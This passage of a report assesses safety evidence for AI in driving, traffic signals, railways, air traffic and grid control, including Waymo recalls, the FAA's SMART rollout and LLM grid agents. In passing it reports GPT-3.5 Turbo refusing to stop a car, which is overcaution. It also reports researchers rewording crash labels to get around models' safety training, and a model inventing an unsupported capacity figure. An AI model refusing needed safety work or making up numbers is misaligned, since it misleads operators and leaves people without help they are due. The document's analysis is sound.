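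### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

The next recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Because every car had the same software, this one case was enough for Waymo to decide four days later to recall 3,791 vehicles.

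With no permanent repair ready, Waymo used weather information and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could operate. This avoids the hazard without requiring improvements to the model, but only if the weather information and maps identify the dangerous roads in time. The cars could still encounter the hazard if a water main burst on a dry day.

Construction zones proved harder. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that entered closed freeway areas that spring:

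| Date | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same kind of closure, so these entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13. Shared faults of this kind are also harder to find in advance, because a fleet may drive for months before it meets a closure that its software mishandles, and then several cars make the mistake on the same night.

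After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations responded to planned closures. This did not prevent the May events, after which the company restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

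The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then made another update to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but within days three more cars drove into coned-off lanes. California's freeway ban took effect on 11 November. The state regulator also cited an incident, reported by Paoletto, in which a car tried to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280.

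Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States and, on 19 November, filed two more recalls. Both cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy for it. The other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo filed that recall after a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

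Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. But road workers rely on drivers to stay out of closed lanes, and a car at freeway speed leaves them little time to get away. A few entries without a collision are weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. If 24 entries had all ended safely, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 12%, or higher if several cars entered the same closure.

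### Can anyone trace these faults to the foundation model?

Waymo has described the foundation model behind its driving software, but its recall reports on the school buses, the flooded road and the first construction-zone problem leave it unclear whether that model caused the failures. Waymo left the field for a description of the cause blank in all three reports, and its descriptions of the defects only partly explain them.

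| Fault | What Waymo described | Where the error may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | A new prediction method made the car treat itself as being in the bus's way | The predictions, the rule about priority vehicles, or how they interacted |
| Driving into flood water | The car detected possibly impassable water, slowed and continued | The estimate of the danger, or the decision to continue |
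| Entering construction zones | The car gave too much weight to other hazards, did not recognise the zone, or both | Recognition, planning or both |

The school-bus fault appears to be the one most closely linked to the foundation model. It began with a change to the car's predictions of other road users, which in Waymo's published design come from the foundation model's world decoder. But the recall report does not specify whether the new prediction method was part of the world decoder, or whether the August release used that design. A conventional prediction program combined with the same rule about priority vehicles could have produced the same error.

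In the flooding case, the evidence shows that the model detected the water. It may have underestimated the depth, or a separate planning component may have allowed too much risk. For the construction zones, Waymo's wording, "and/or", leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and drove in anyway.

Engineers with the recordings could narrow down the cause. They could replay each school bus encounter with the old prediction method and then with the new one, keeping everything else the same. If the car continued past the bus only with the new method, the change in predictions would be the trigger. They would then need to know whether Waymo had distilled that method from its foundation model, and whether the larger teacher model made the same mistake. If the teacher predicted correctly, the error arose during distillation or later.

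The public documents do not contain this information, so the recalls are evidence about Waymo's complete system and not about foundation models in general. The same limit applies to the favourable crash record. Waymo does not publish its crashes and miles by software version, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the 95% reduction came from the foundation model and how much from the sensors, the conventional software, the remote staff or the choice of streets.

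## Traffic management on roads, railways and in the air

An AI traffic management system can affect every vehicle in a district or every flight over a country, whereas a driving model controls one vehicle at a time. But the traffic system usually has less authority, because a traffic-light controller, railway signalling equipment or an air traffic controller comes between its output and the traffic. The safety case therefore depends heavily on which of the AI's errors that equipment or person can stop.

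| Use | What the AI does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that choose signal phases | Pick which traffic gets a green light next | Research |
| Beijing, 13 junctions | Controls signal timings | Live pilot |
| Shanghai, more than 1,200 junctions | Suggests lane and signal changes, and adjusts some lights automatically | Live operation |
| US railway safety tools | Fill in accident forms and answer questions about safety policy | Prototypes, outside train control |
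| SMART, US air traffic | Recommends routes to the people who manage air traffic | Live nationwide, advisory only |

After simulation and before live operation, engineers can run a model in shadow mode, recording the choices it makes from live data while the existing system stays in control. This puts nobody at risk but, like an open-loop driving test, it doesn't test how the model would handle the consequences of its own choices.

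Signals that adapt to traffic are much older than foundation models. SCATS, from Sydney, and SCOOT, from Britain, have used detector data to adjust signal timings for decades. When a city reports that AI has improved its traffic, the software may not contain a foundation model, and results from one kind of system are not evidence about the other.

### What the signal controller enforces

A phase is a set of movements that get a green light together, such as all traffic going north and south. Detectors in or above the road count the vehicles on each approach. Software uses the counts to decide whether to extend the current phase or switch to another. A controller in a roadside cabinet then carries out the change, but only after the current phase has had its minimum green time. It shows amber, and usually a short red in every direction, before the next green.

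The amber and all-red intervals at a traffic signal depend on how long cars take to stop or clear the junction. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 46 metres to stop if the driver takes a second to react and the car then slows by 3 metres per second every second. A driver slightly closer than that has to carry on and takes 3.3 seconds to reach the line, so the amber should last at least that long. A 5-metre car then takes another 1.8 seconds to clear a junction 20 metres wide, which the all-red interval has to cover. The signal must also allow time for pedestrians, and a person walking at 1 metre per second needs 12 seconds to cross a 12-metre road.

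A separate device, the conflict monitor, checks the lamps themselves. If two conflicting greens appear together, it switches the junction to flashing lights. It is a very simple runtime monitor, and engineers can test it without knowing anything about the software that chooses the phases.

If a language model can only request a phase, even random requests cannot shorten the amber or give crossing streams of traffic a green at the same time. The model can still cause harm, for example by leaving one approach waiting so long that drivers ignore the red light, or by switching phases so often that more drivers have to decide whether to brake for an amber.

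The protection is weaker if the model can also change the controller's settings. *Chat2SPaT* deals with plans with many timing values for each junction. A tool that can overwrite the clearance times could create a hazard the conflict monitor would miss, because the greens would still appear one after the other. Beijing's safety case would therefore have to specify which values the large model can change.

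### Choosing the next phase

A language model that controls traffic lights has to compete with very simple rules. One, called max pressure, subtracts the queue on the road ahead from the queue waiting to enter it, and gives green to the phase with the largest difference. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 2 are queuing on the road beyond, the pressure is 10. If 15 cars are waiting to go east but 11 are queuing beyond, the pressure is only 4, so the northbound cars go first. A few lines of code can do this almost instantly, and an engineer can check every decision by hand.

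Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLight*, proposed using language models to control traffic signals. *DGLight* trains a version of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to produce a signal decision and its reasoning. A second network, the critic, estimates how good each decision is for traffic, and training makes the model more likely to produce highly rated decisions. HeraldLight, described in *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (2025), also sets the length of each green light to the second. Its developers leave deployment in real traffic to future work.

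One of the main attractions of these models is that engineers can read a written explanation of why the lights changed, but a plausible explanation may not give the real reason. If the critic scores only the decision, training does nothing to make the explanation true. Engineers could test the explanation by changing the input. If the stated reason for choosing the northbound phase is a long queue, removing that queue should usually change the choice.

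A useful comparison would choose a city not used in training, because learned controllers often do worse in new cities, and run the language model, max pressure and the city's existing signal plan on the same traffic. If the language model only matched max pressure, a city would have little reason to do the extra work of assuring it.

### Late answers, displaced queues and unusual events

A late response from the model is less dangerous at a junction than in a moving car. If the model doesn't respond in time, the signal controller can keep the current green until a maximum time and then move to the next phase in a fixed order. The lights still follow the clearance rules, although traffic may flow badly.

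Delay becomes a bigger problem as the system grows. If 1,200 junctions each sent a request to a central model every ten seconds, the model would receive 7,200 requests a minute. Gao, Movaghar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models*, warn that thousands of requests a minute can overload a remote service or add seconds of delay, which pushes designers towards smaller models on local servers. Tests of the large model would then provide only indirect evidence about the smaller one that controls the lights.

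A model can also improve traffic at one junction by moving the queue to another. Suppose the road between junctions A and B is 280 metres long. At 7 metres per car, each lane holds 40 cars. If a new plan at A sends five more cars a minute into each lane than B can release, the lanes fill in eight minutes and the queue then blocks A. Measurements at A for the first five minutes would show a clear improvement. Beijing's pilot covers only 13 junctions, so a fair assessment would also count the cars queuing at junctions just outside the pilot area.

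A controller that gives longer queues more green time can respond badly to incidents. If a lorry breaks down just beyond the lights, the queue behind it grows, so the controller gives that approach more green time even though the cars cannot move, and keeps traffic on the other approaches waiting. Max pressure avoids this only if its detectors cover the blocked road beyond the lights.

A language model could in principle do better, because it can read a message saying that a lorry has blocked the left lane. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) applies language models to signal control in such unforeseen incidents. But good results on a list of invented incidents would not establish a failure rate for real ones, which are hard to list in advance. The model could also make a jam worse if someone reported the wrong lane or junction.

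General-purpose safety training can also cause problems. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes researchers who used language models to classify crash severity and had to reword sensitive labels such as "Fatal accident" to work around the models' alignment training. Like GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop the car, this suggests that training a model to avoid harmful topics can interfere with safety work that requires discussing them, such as managing a serious crash.

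### What average delay leaves out

Researchers usually judge signal control by average delay or travel time. These measures are practical because a few hours of traffic provide thousands of measurements, whereas a junction may have only one or two injury crashes a year. Delay also matters to drivers and to the cities that pay for the signals.

A simple formula shows how delay can fall while danger increases. If cars arrive steadily and the queue clears in every cycle, the average delay on an approach is:

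r² / (2C(1 − v/s))

Here r is the time in each cycle when cars cannot go, C is the length of the cycle, v is the rate at which cars arrive and s is the rate at which a queue leaves on green. The r is squared because a longer red makes more cars wait and makes each one wait longer.

Suppose a junction has two phases and a 60-second cycle, and each change uses 3 seconds of amber and 2 seconds of all-red. Each phase then has 25 seconds of green, and traffic on each approach waits for up to 35 seconds. If v/s, the ratio of arrival flow to saturation flow, is 0.35, the average delay is 15.7 seconds. Removing the all-red interval cuts the maximum wait to 33 seconds and the average delay by 11%, to 14 seconds, but it also removes the time that a car entering at the end of amber needs to clear the junction.

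A simulation might not reveal the danger of a signal plan without clearance times, because many traffic simulators move cars by rules that prevent collisions. In such a simulator, the plan would look better than a safe one. This is a good reason to set clearance times in the controller, where an optimisation program cannot remove or shorten them to reduce delay.

Higher speeds are just as hard to interpret. Average speeds on Shanghai's major road sections rose by 14.3%, but we cannot tell from this figure alone whether cars drove faster or stopped less often. If every car had driven 14.3% faster, its energy in a crash would have risen by 31%, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. But if cars stopped less often and their top speeds stayed the same, crashes need not have become more severe.

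Average vehicle delay also leaves out people on foot. A plan that saves 500 drivers 4 seconds each looks successful even if 20 pedestrians each wait an extra minute, and some of them may cross on red instead.

A city could measure safety directly if the deployment were large enough. Suppose each junction has two injury crashes a year. Thirteen junctions would have 26 crashes, and a system that prevented a fifth of them would reduce the count to about 21, which could easily happen by chance. With 1,200 junctions, the same improvement would reduce 2,400 crashes to 1,920. Chance typically shifts a count of that size by only about 50, so a year of crash records would show the effect. Shanghai could make this comparison if it published crash data for junctions with the system and for similar junctions without it. The second group is needed because weather, policing and roadworks also affect the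 totals.

### Two railway prototypes

The clearest public example on the railways is a pair of prototypes that Papalexakis, Chen and Dong (2025) built with funding from the US Department of Transportation and describe in *Towards Building a Foundation AI Model for Railway Safety*. Neither prototype controls trains or signals.

The first prototype collects news articles about collisions at level crossings and uses a language model to fill in Form 57, the official accident form of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). Official investigations can take days or weeks, and local railway committees want information sooner. To test the system, Papalexakis and colleagues matched articles with FRA records. This is a strong test design because the records provide answers that do not come from a language model.

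A typical article doesn't contain enough facts to fill every field in a form. If the article doesn't mention whether the crossing's warning lights were working, the right entry is "unknown". A model that guesses a likely answer instead could lead a committee to overlook a broken warning light. An accuracy figure for the whole form could hide this error, so testers would need to score the fields that the article doesn't cover separately from the rest.

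The second prototype answers questions about railway safety policy. Papalexakis and colleagues used FRA documents to generate practice questions that covered 94.4% of the topics. When they trained a search tool on these questions, the share of searches that put the right result first improved by 13.02% over the baseline.

These figures cover questions and searches, not the accuracy of the final answers. A model can receive the right document and still misread an exception or invent a rule. Gao, Movaghar and colleagues cite rates of invented content from 3% of answers for ChatGPT to 27% for some rivals. Those rates depend on the models and questions, so they are a poor guide to how a current model would perform on railway rules. To measure the danger, railway experts would have to check a few hundred answers and count the errors that could lead someone to act unsafely.

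Using a language model as the examiner would be cheaper, but Papalexakis and colleagues found that such judges were strongly biased towards superficial writing style over content. The judges' scores did not correlate with how well the search tool performed. A safety case that relies on an AI judge, for railways or anything else, therefore needs evidence that the judge can detect a well-written wrong answer.

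### SMART and the people it advises

The largest live example in aviation is SMART, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in autumn 2026. According to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), it combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where the sky will become too crowded. A team near Washington reviews the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to air traffic controllers. Ortutay and Funk describe SMART's core as an "AI-supported engine", which could mean a foundation model, a conventional forecasting model or both. SMART's record is therefore evidence about AI advice in air traffic, but not necessarily about foundation models.

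Several people see a recommendation before any aircraft changes course, but if they all rely on the same wrong forecast, they may all approve a bad route.

According to FAA figures reported by Ortutay and Funk, SMART helped 180 flights change route in a first trial around Washington. On average, each flight took 10 minutes less and used 80 fewer gallons of fuel, saving 30 hours in total. The figures cover only the flights that changed route, so they do not show whether other flights had to wait longer as a result. They also measure efficiency, not safety. Even if none of the 180 changes caused a safety problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as 1.7% under the zero-failure rule, or 17 a day if the system rerouted 1,000 flights daily. Flights that avoid the same storm are not independent trials, so the real limit would be higher.

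Part of the expected saving comes from using airspace that the FAA would previously have closed. The agency usually blocks off large rectangles around bad weather, although storms are irregular and may have safe gaps between them. SMART is supposed to help controllers use those gaps. But a storm moving at 40 km/h travels 10 km in 15 minutes, so a gap can narrow or close before an aircraft reaches it. The rectangles waste airspace but provide a margin for forecasting errors. The safety case would have to show how much of that margin remains and how quickly controllers can reroute an aircraft when the forecast is wrong.

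In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports for the FAA's SMART software. They had also heard that some frontline staff learned of the trial only days before it began, or not at all. Later that month, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to audit the software. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its air traffic control centres on 10 November. In late November, House Democrats were still seeking details of safety testing, training and oversight, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). SMART may have been tested, but outsiders cannot judge any tests without public reports.

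Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a working tool of this kind, though Europe's air traffic authority is testing one. That leaves no foreign operating record to fill the gap.

Tools that listen to controllers and pilots would bring a different risk. An instruction to an aircraft, called a clearance, packs a call sign, a height and a heading into a few words, and one wrong digit can matter. Suppose a clearance has 12 essential words and a speech recogniser gets 1% of words wrong. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in the clearance is:

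1 − 0.99^12 = 11%

It would be 68% at the 9% word error rate in the best of the Talk2Drive runs. Pilots already repeat clearances so that controllers can catch misheard speech, but this checks what the pilot heard, not what the software wrote down. A useful trial would therefore report how many clearances, rather than just words, the software got wrong, and how many of those errors a person noticed in time.

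### The ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States from about 3:30 pm to 8:15 pm Eastern Time. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that this was the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The new AI system, SMART, had gone nationwide three days earlier, so it was easy to suspect that it was the cause.

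The evidence points to a network fault. According to the FAA's account in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded an old communications network, disrupting radar feeds and aircraft communications at 17 of the 22 centres. Investigators found excess traffic at a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the network provider L3Harris had been installing a new router. In CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), unnamed sources also blamed a network update.

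When L3Harris blocked both sites, the network stabilised. This is much better evidence that the sites were the source of the problem than the order of events is. The FAA and L3Harris were still investigating why the flood began.

The FAA says SMART was not involved in the outage because it does not feed the air traffic control system. That could be true even if controllers receive SMART's recommendations, provided people pass them on. But Air Space Intelligence, which designed SMART, also denied that its "integration with FAA and ATC" had caused the outage, which suggests some connection. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, so an independent investigator would want to examine how the systems connect and check the network logs for traffic from SMART.

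Even if SMART did not cause the outage, the outage is not evidence that SMART is safe, because it tested radios, radar feeds and emergency procedures rather than the quality of route recommendations. It does show that one fault can affect most of the country's centres within an afternoon. SMART carries a similar risk because it serves all 22 centres from one office, so a single bad forecast could affect many of them at once.

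The day also shows that traffic management can be safe while causing severe delay. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights, some for reasons other than the ground stop, but all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. The FAA accepted the delay to reduce the risk of a collision. Training a system only to minimise delay would penalise it for recommending the same decision.

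## Grid operation

When its communications network failed, the FAA could keep aircraft on the ground until engineers had dealt with the fault. A grid operator cannot pause in this way because power stations must generate electricity at almost the same moment customers use it, so the closest equivalent to a ground stop is to cut customers off.

### Balance, limits and the N-1 criterion

Control-room staff have three continuous tasks. They keep supply equal to demand, because a shortfall slows the generators and lowers the grid's frequency. They keep the load on every line below its rating and the voltage at every bus within its allowed range. They also make sure that losing any single component would not push the grid past those limits, a requirement called the N-1 criterion.

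Suppose three identical lines supply a city that needs 180 MW, and each line can carry 100 MW. Normally each carries 60 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, so the criterion holds. If a second fails before the operators have responded, the last line has to carry 180 MW, so its protective equipment disconnects it and the city loses power. In a larger network, the power would shift to other lines, which could then overload and disconnect too, a sequence engineers call a cascading failure.

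After the first failure, both remaining lines are within their ratings, but the grid no longer satisfies the N-1 criterion, so the operators have to act, for example by starting a power station inside the city. An AI tool that checked only the present loads would not detect the problem.

### Where a foundation model could enter

| Use | What the model produces | What could catch an error |
|---|---|---|
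| Forecasting | Expected demand, wind or solar output | Reserve generation, and later the true value |
| Fast power flow | Estimated voltages and line loads | A conventional power-flow program |
| Study automation | A choice of simulations and a report | An engineer who reviews the study |
| Advice | An answer or a recommendation | The operator |
| Switching | A list of lines to open or close | Power-flow and N-1 checks, then the operator |

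Evidence accumulates fastest for forecasting because operators learn the actual value within hours or days. They can compare an hourly demand forecast with actual demand 8,760 times a year, though few of those hours fall during a heatwave or a storm.

Models that calculate power flow quickly learn mainly from simulated grids. In the software described in *gridfm-datakit-v1* (2025), a model learns to fill in hidden values, with a penalty that discourages but does not rule out answers that break the power balance equations. Engineers can then adapt the model to estimate which lines would overload after a failure.

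Such models are usually compared with the DC approximation, a simplified calculation that engineers have used for decades. Jolotia and Pareek found that all three models they tested lost more accuracy when a line was added to a grid than when one was removed. As the added lines got longer, two of the models eventually did worse than the DC approximation. The models also lose accuracy at unfamiliar, high loads. This is a particular problem because a small increase in load causes a larger fall in voltage at such loads, and operators most need accurate estimates there.

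How much such errors matter depends on how the operator uses the estimate. Bhan and colleagues suggest using GridSFM's answer as a starting point for a conventional program. A poor starting point may slow that program or stop it from finding a solution, but the program still checks any solution against the equations. The risk is greater if the operator uses the model to select which failures to simulate in full, because the conventional program never checks a dangerous failure that the model screens out.

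### Grid-Mind: choosing the right simulation

Anyone who wants to connect a solar farm or a data centre to the grid needs a study of its effects. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes a language-model agent that runs such studies. The model extracts the project's location, size and type from a user's typed request, then chooses among 11 tools, most of which run simulations or look up grid data.

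A full study begins with a power-flow calculation and an N-1 check. For solar, wind and battery projects, the study can also simulate how generators respond to a short circuit and check whether the grid is strong enough where the project connects. Conventional software determines whether the project passes, and the language model explains the result.

Shamseldein tested the agent with the model DeepSeek-V3 on 50 requests about the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard research grid. The agent chose the right tool, or correctly used none, in 42 cases (84%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 71% to 93%).

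| Type of request | Correct |
|---|---|
| Information missing | 15 of 15 |
| Complete request | 11 of 16 |
| Clarification, then a study | 5 of 6 |
| Question about an earlier result | 5 of 5 |
| Unusual request, such as a project of zero MW | 2 of 4 |
| Question about theory | 4 of 4 |

The perfect score on requests with missing information is weak evidence of the language model's ability. An earlier version of the agent handled only 2 of those 15 requests correctly. Shamseldein then added ordinary code that asks for the missing details before the model receives the request, and tested the same 15 again. On the other 35 requests, the agent handled 27 correctly (77%, with an interval of 60% to 90%).

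Most of the remaining errors were unnecessary questions, such as asking the user to confirm the type of project. These waste time but do not produce a wrong study. But choosing the right tool does not guarantee a right answer, and Shamseldein has not yet compared the agent's numerical results with established utility studies.

The test has no human or rule-based baseline, but Shamseldein also tried DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o on the eight complete requests to connect a load. DeepSeek-R1 chose correctly five times, the same as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o never ran a study because it kept returning requests for confirmation.

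The most dangerous failure occurred during development, when a user asked how much load bus 14 could take and DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW without running a simulation. The true limit was 3.9 MW. Shamseldein then added stricter instructions, code that sends capacity questions straight to the simulator, and a scan for unsupported numbers in the answer. In a later test of eight capacity questions, both DeepSeek models used the simulator even with the last two protections switched off, so the test cannot show that those protections help. Zero failures in eight questions is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

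Two of the pass criteria are weaker than they sound. A project normally fails the N-1 stage only if it creates a new problem. If losing one line already overloads another by 15%, a project that raises the overload to 30% can still pass, unless the user has switched on a stricter option. In the short-circuit simulation, a project passes if the run finishes and the generators end within one full electrical turn of each other, even if voltages stay too low. Shamseldein describes these dynamic checks as screening that cannot replace a utility's own checks.

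The agent recommends approving or rejecting the project, or marks it as borderline. Shamseldein intends it to send a case to a person when a calculation fails or information is missing. It has not yet been tested on real utility cases.

### Switching lines during wildfire shutoffs

An error in a connection study can be caught before the project is built, but switching changes the grid immediately. The language model in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, which plans extra disconnections during wildfire shutoffs, can propose opening at most three lines. Opening a line can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere because power divides among parallel paths according to their electrical properties, not their ratings.

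The researchers split 200 simulated shutoffs on the 118-bus grid between training and testing. An optimisation program found the best plan for each shutoff using the DC approximation, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to imitate those plans. They then trained it further on 440 pairs of plans, using a full power-flow calculation to determine which plan in each pair gave better voltages.

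The study compared the fine-tuned language model with two baselines. For the same model without fine-tuning, the power-flow program could find no solution for the proposed plans in half of the scenarios. Fine-tuning cut this failure rate to single digits. The other baseline, a small neural network with one hidden layer, had the lowest failure rate of all but sometimes proposed very expensive plans. The fine-tuned model therefore has an advantage on cost, but the results do not show that it is the safer choice.

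A plan that breaks voltage limits can score better than one that stays within them, because the voltage score adds up every deviation from the nominal voltage, including deviations within the allowed range. Lower scores are better. A plan that leaves 100 buses 1% away from nominal scores 1.0, while a plan that leaves five buses 10% away scores 0.5, even though those five buses exceed the usual limit of 5%. The comparison also leaves out any scenario in which the power-flow program failed to solve a plan from either fine-tuned version or the small network.

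The language model receives a list of lines and their status but no numerical data such as loads. It may therefore have learned which lines usually help on this grid. That knowledge would not transfer to another network, or perhaps even to a different pattern of demand.

Software checks that each plan has the right format, opens only available lines and stays within the limit of three. It then checks the plan with the DC approximation and, optionally, a full power-flow calculation. The paper describes no N-1 check. In the city with three lines, opening one would leave the other two at 90 MW each. The plan would pass a power-flow check, but the next failure would black out the city. The operator makes the final decision in this design and would also need the N-1 result.

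### An assistant for a transmission control room

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes an assistant that answers operators' questions about the Greek transmission network. The assistant uses a simplified model of the network (35 buses and 46 lines) and real measurements of demand and generation.

If an operator asks for yesterday's highest demand, the language model proposes a tool and the dates to look up. A separate layer of conventional software checks that the tool is on an approved list and that the request is valid. The tool runs, and the layer gives the model a summary in which each result has a label, such as F1. The model writes its answer using the labels, and the layer replaces them with the actual values. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the tool's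 results instead.

The layer also limits the number of steps and requires the operator's approval before the assistant simulates a line failure or starts either of two kinds of forecast. The assistant has no tool that can switch anything on the real grid.

The benchmark has 118 tasks, including invalid requests, missing data and attempts to trick the model. In five repetitions, or 590 runs, the assistant completed 93.7% of tasks, and the layer enforced its rules every time. The model proposed a forbidden tool 15 times, and the layer blocked all 15 proposals.

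Mylonas and colleagues put the 95% lower limit on compliance at about 99.5%, but they note that repeated runs are not independent samples of real use. Only 87 of the 118 requests have distinct wording. If repeats add no information, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. The design is stronger evidence, because the rules are enforced by conventional code that engineers can inspect.

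Two baselines separate what the layer adds from what the language model adds. Each system ran the benchmark three times.

| System | Right tool and inputs | Ordinary tasks completed | Restricted actions run without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the layer | 96.8% | 92.5% | 0 of 45 |
| Language model without the layer | 95.2% | 47.3% | 45 of 45 |
| Fixed rules with the layer | 77.4% | 77.4% | 0 of 45 |

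Without the layer, the model nearly always found the right tool but often gave numbers that the tool's results did not support. The fixed rules violated no restrictions but interpreted fewer requests correctly.

The layer cannot detect when the model answers the wrong question. In 11 of the 310 ordinary runs in the main test, the assistant retrieved the wrong information, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand, or data for the neighbouring hour. The numbers were genuine and the answer included their source, so an attentive operator could notice the mistake. At that rate, an operator who asked 20 questions per shift would receive at least one such answer in about half of shifts.

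Even the right tool can return a number that is wrong for the real grid. To simulate a given hour, the software divides the measured national demand equally among the grid model's 20 loads. A city and a rural area can therefore have the same simulated demand, so the calculated line loads may differ greatly from the true ones.

In the tests, a program approved the restricted actions automatically, and no operators took part. In three runs, the model asked for approval to simulate one line failure when the task required two. The layer correctly held the request, but it is unknown whether a busy person would notice the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues plan to compare operators' work with and without the assistant, including whether operators catch answers from the wrong source.

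### What grid operators use in 2026

The clearest live example comes from the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies there submit more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a group of AI agents now reviews more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, comparing them with past outages and flagging anomalies. Human reviewers make the final decisions. A chatbot also answers questions about operating procedures, with citations.

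Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO, and gives processing times but no error rates. The most important figure would be how often the agents fail to flag a faulty request, since reviewers may look less closely at unflagged ones. If ten requests a night had a serious fault and the agents missed 5% of them, they would miss one every two nights on average. At ten a night, CAISO could collect 300 known faulty requests in a month, and if the agents flagged all of them, the rule of 3/n would put the miss rate below about 1%.

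Other tools help operators interpret alarms. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation, offers a tool called aLLarMa for testing. According to EPRI (2026), operators can use it to ask plain-English questions about alarms and network data. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing eGridGPT, which NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) describes as a language model combined with a digital copy of the grid. In these roles the model only advises, but an alarm summary that omits the one important alarm could still delay a response.

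*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists reasons why such tools spread slowly. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, and extreme events may be unlike anything in the training data. Choi also says that utilities avoid cloud services because of security standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is more optimistic. According to Khuhro, it points to ways to build cloud applications for control rooms that comply with those standards.

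Much of what the industry calls AI is narrower machine learning, so its success is not evidence about language models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the Texas grid operator can use machine learning for forecasts and real-time decision support. Wilden reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that uneven results are holding back wider use.

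New York may soon have a fuller record of how utilities use AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that on 17 September the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations. Known uses include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so the length of a list would not show how many foundation models are in use. The lists will also be inventories compiled by the utilities themselves, not independent tests.

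### How these tools can fail

Language models are most likely to invent numbers when they work without tools. *PS-HalluBench* (2026) put 200 questions about power systems to ten language models, and only 39% of the answers were correct. The models did especially badly at checking limits, reasoning about how a network is connected, and numerical analysis. Rojas and colleagues therefore propose reporting a number only if it comes from a trusted program and passes a separate check. This rule makes an agent's numbers more reliable but does not make the agent good at solving problems. Their agent for repairing simulated grids after equipment failures succeeded in 17 of 39 cases.

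A wrong choice of tool is harder to notice because the operator still gets a real figure, just not the one requested. Stating the source and time of the data, as the Greek assistant does, helps only if the operator reads them. For requests that models often confuse, such as forecasts of demand and generation, the software could prompt the operator to choose between them.

A correct calculation can give a wrong answer if the network data are outdated. Suppose a city needs two of its three power lines, and one closed for maintenance at 10 am, but the assistant's data are from 6 am. The assistant would report that the city could safely lose a line, when the next failure would cause a blackout. The assistant should therefore show the age of its data and give no answer when the data are too old.

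Advice can also satisfy steady-state limits and still leave the grid unstable. A power-flow calculation assumes that the grid settles and describes its settled state. In the first seconds after a short circuit, generators speed up or slow down and may fall out of step with each other. The tests of the switching model and the Greek assistant covered only steady-state conditions, so they provide no evidence about what happens in those seconds.

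Without an audit trail, engineers cannot find out which of these failures occurred. A useful record would contain the request, the model version, the network data, each tool's inputs and results, and what the operator approved. The Greek assistant recorded every action in its tests, but according to the expert Wilden cites, most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done.

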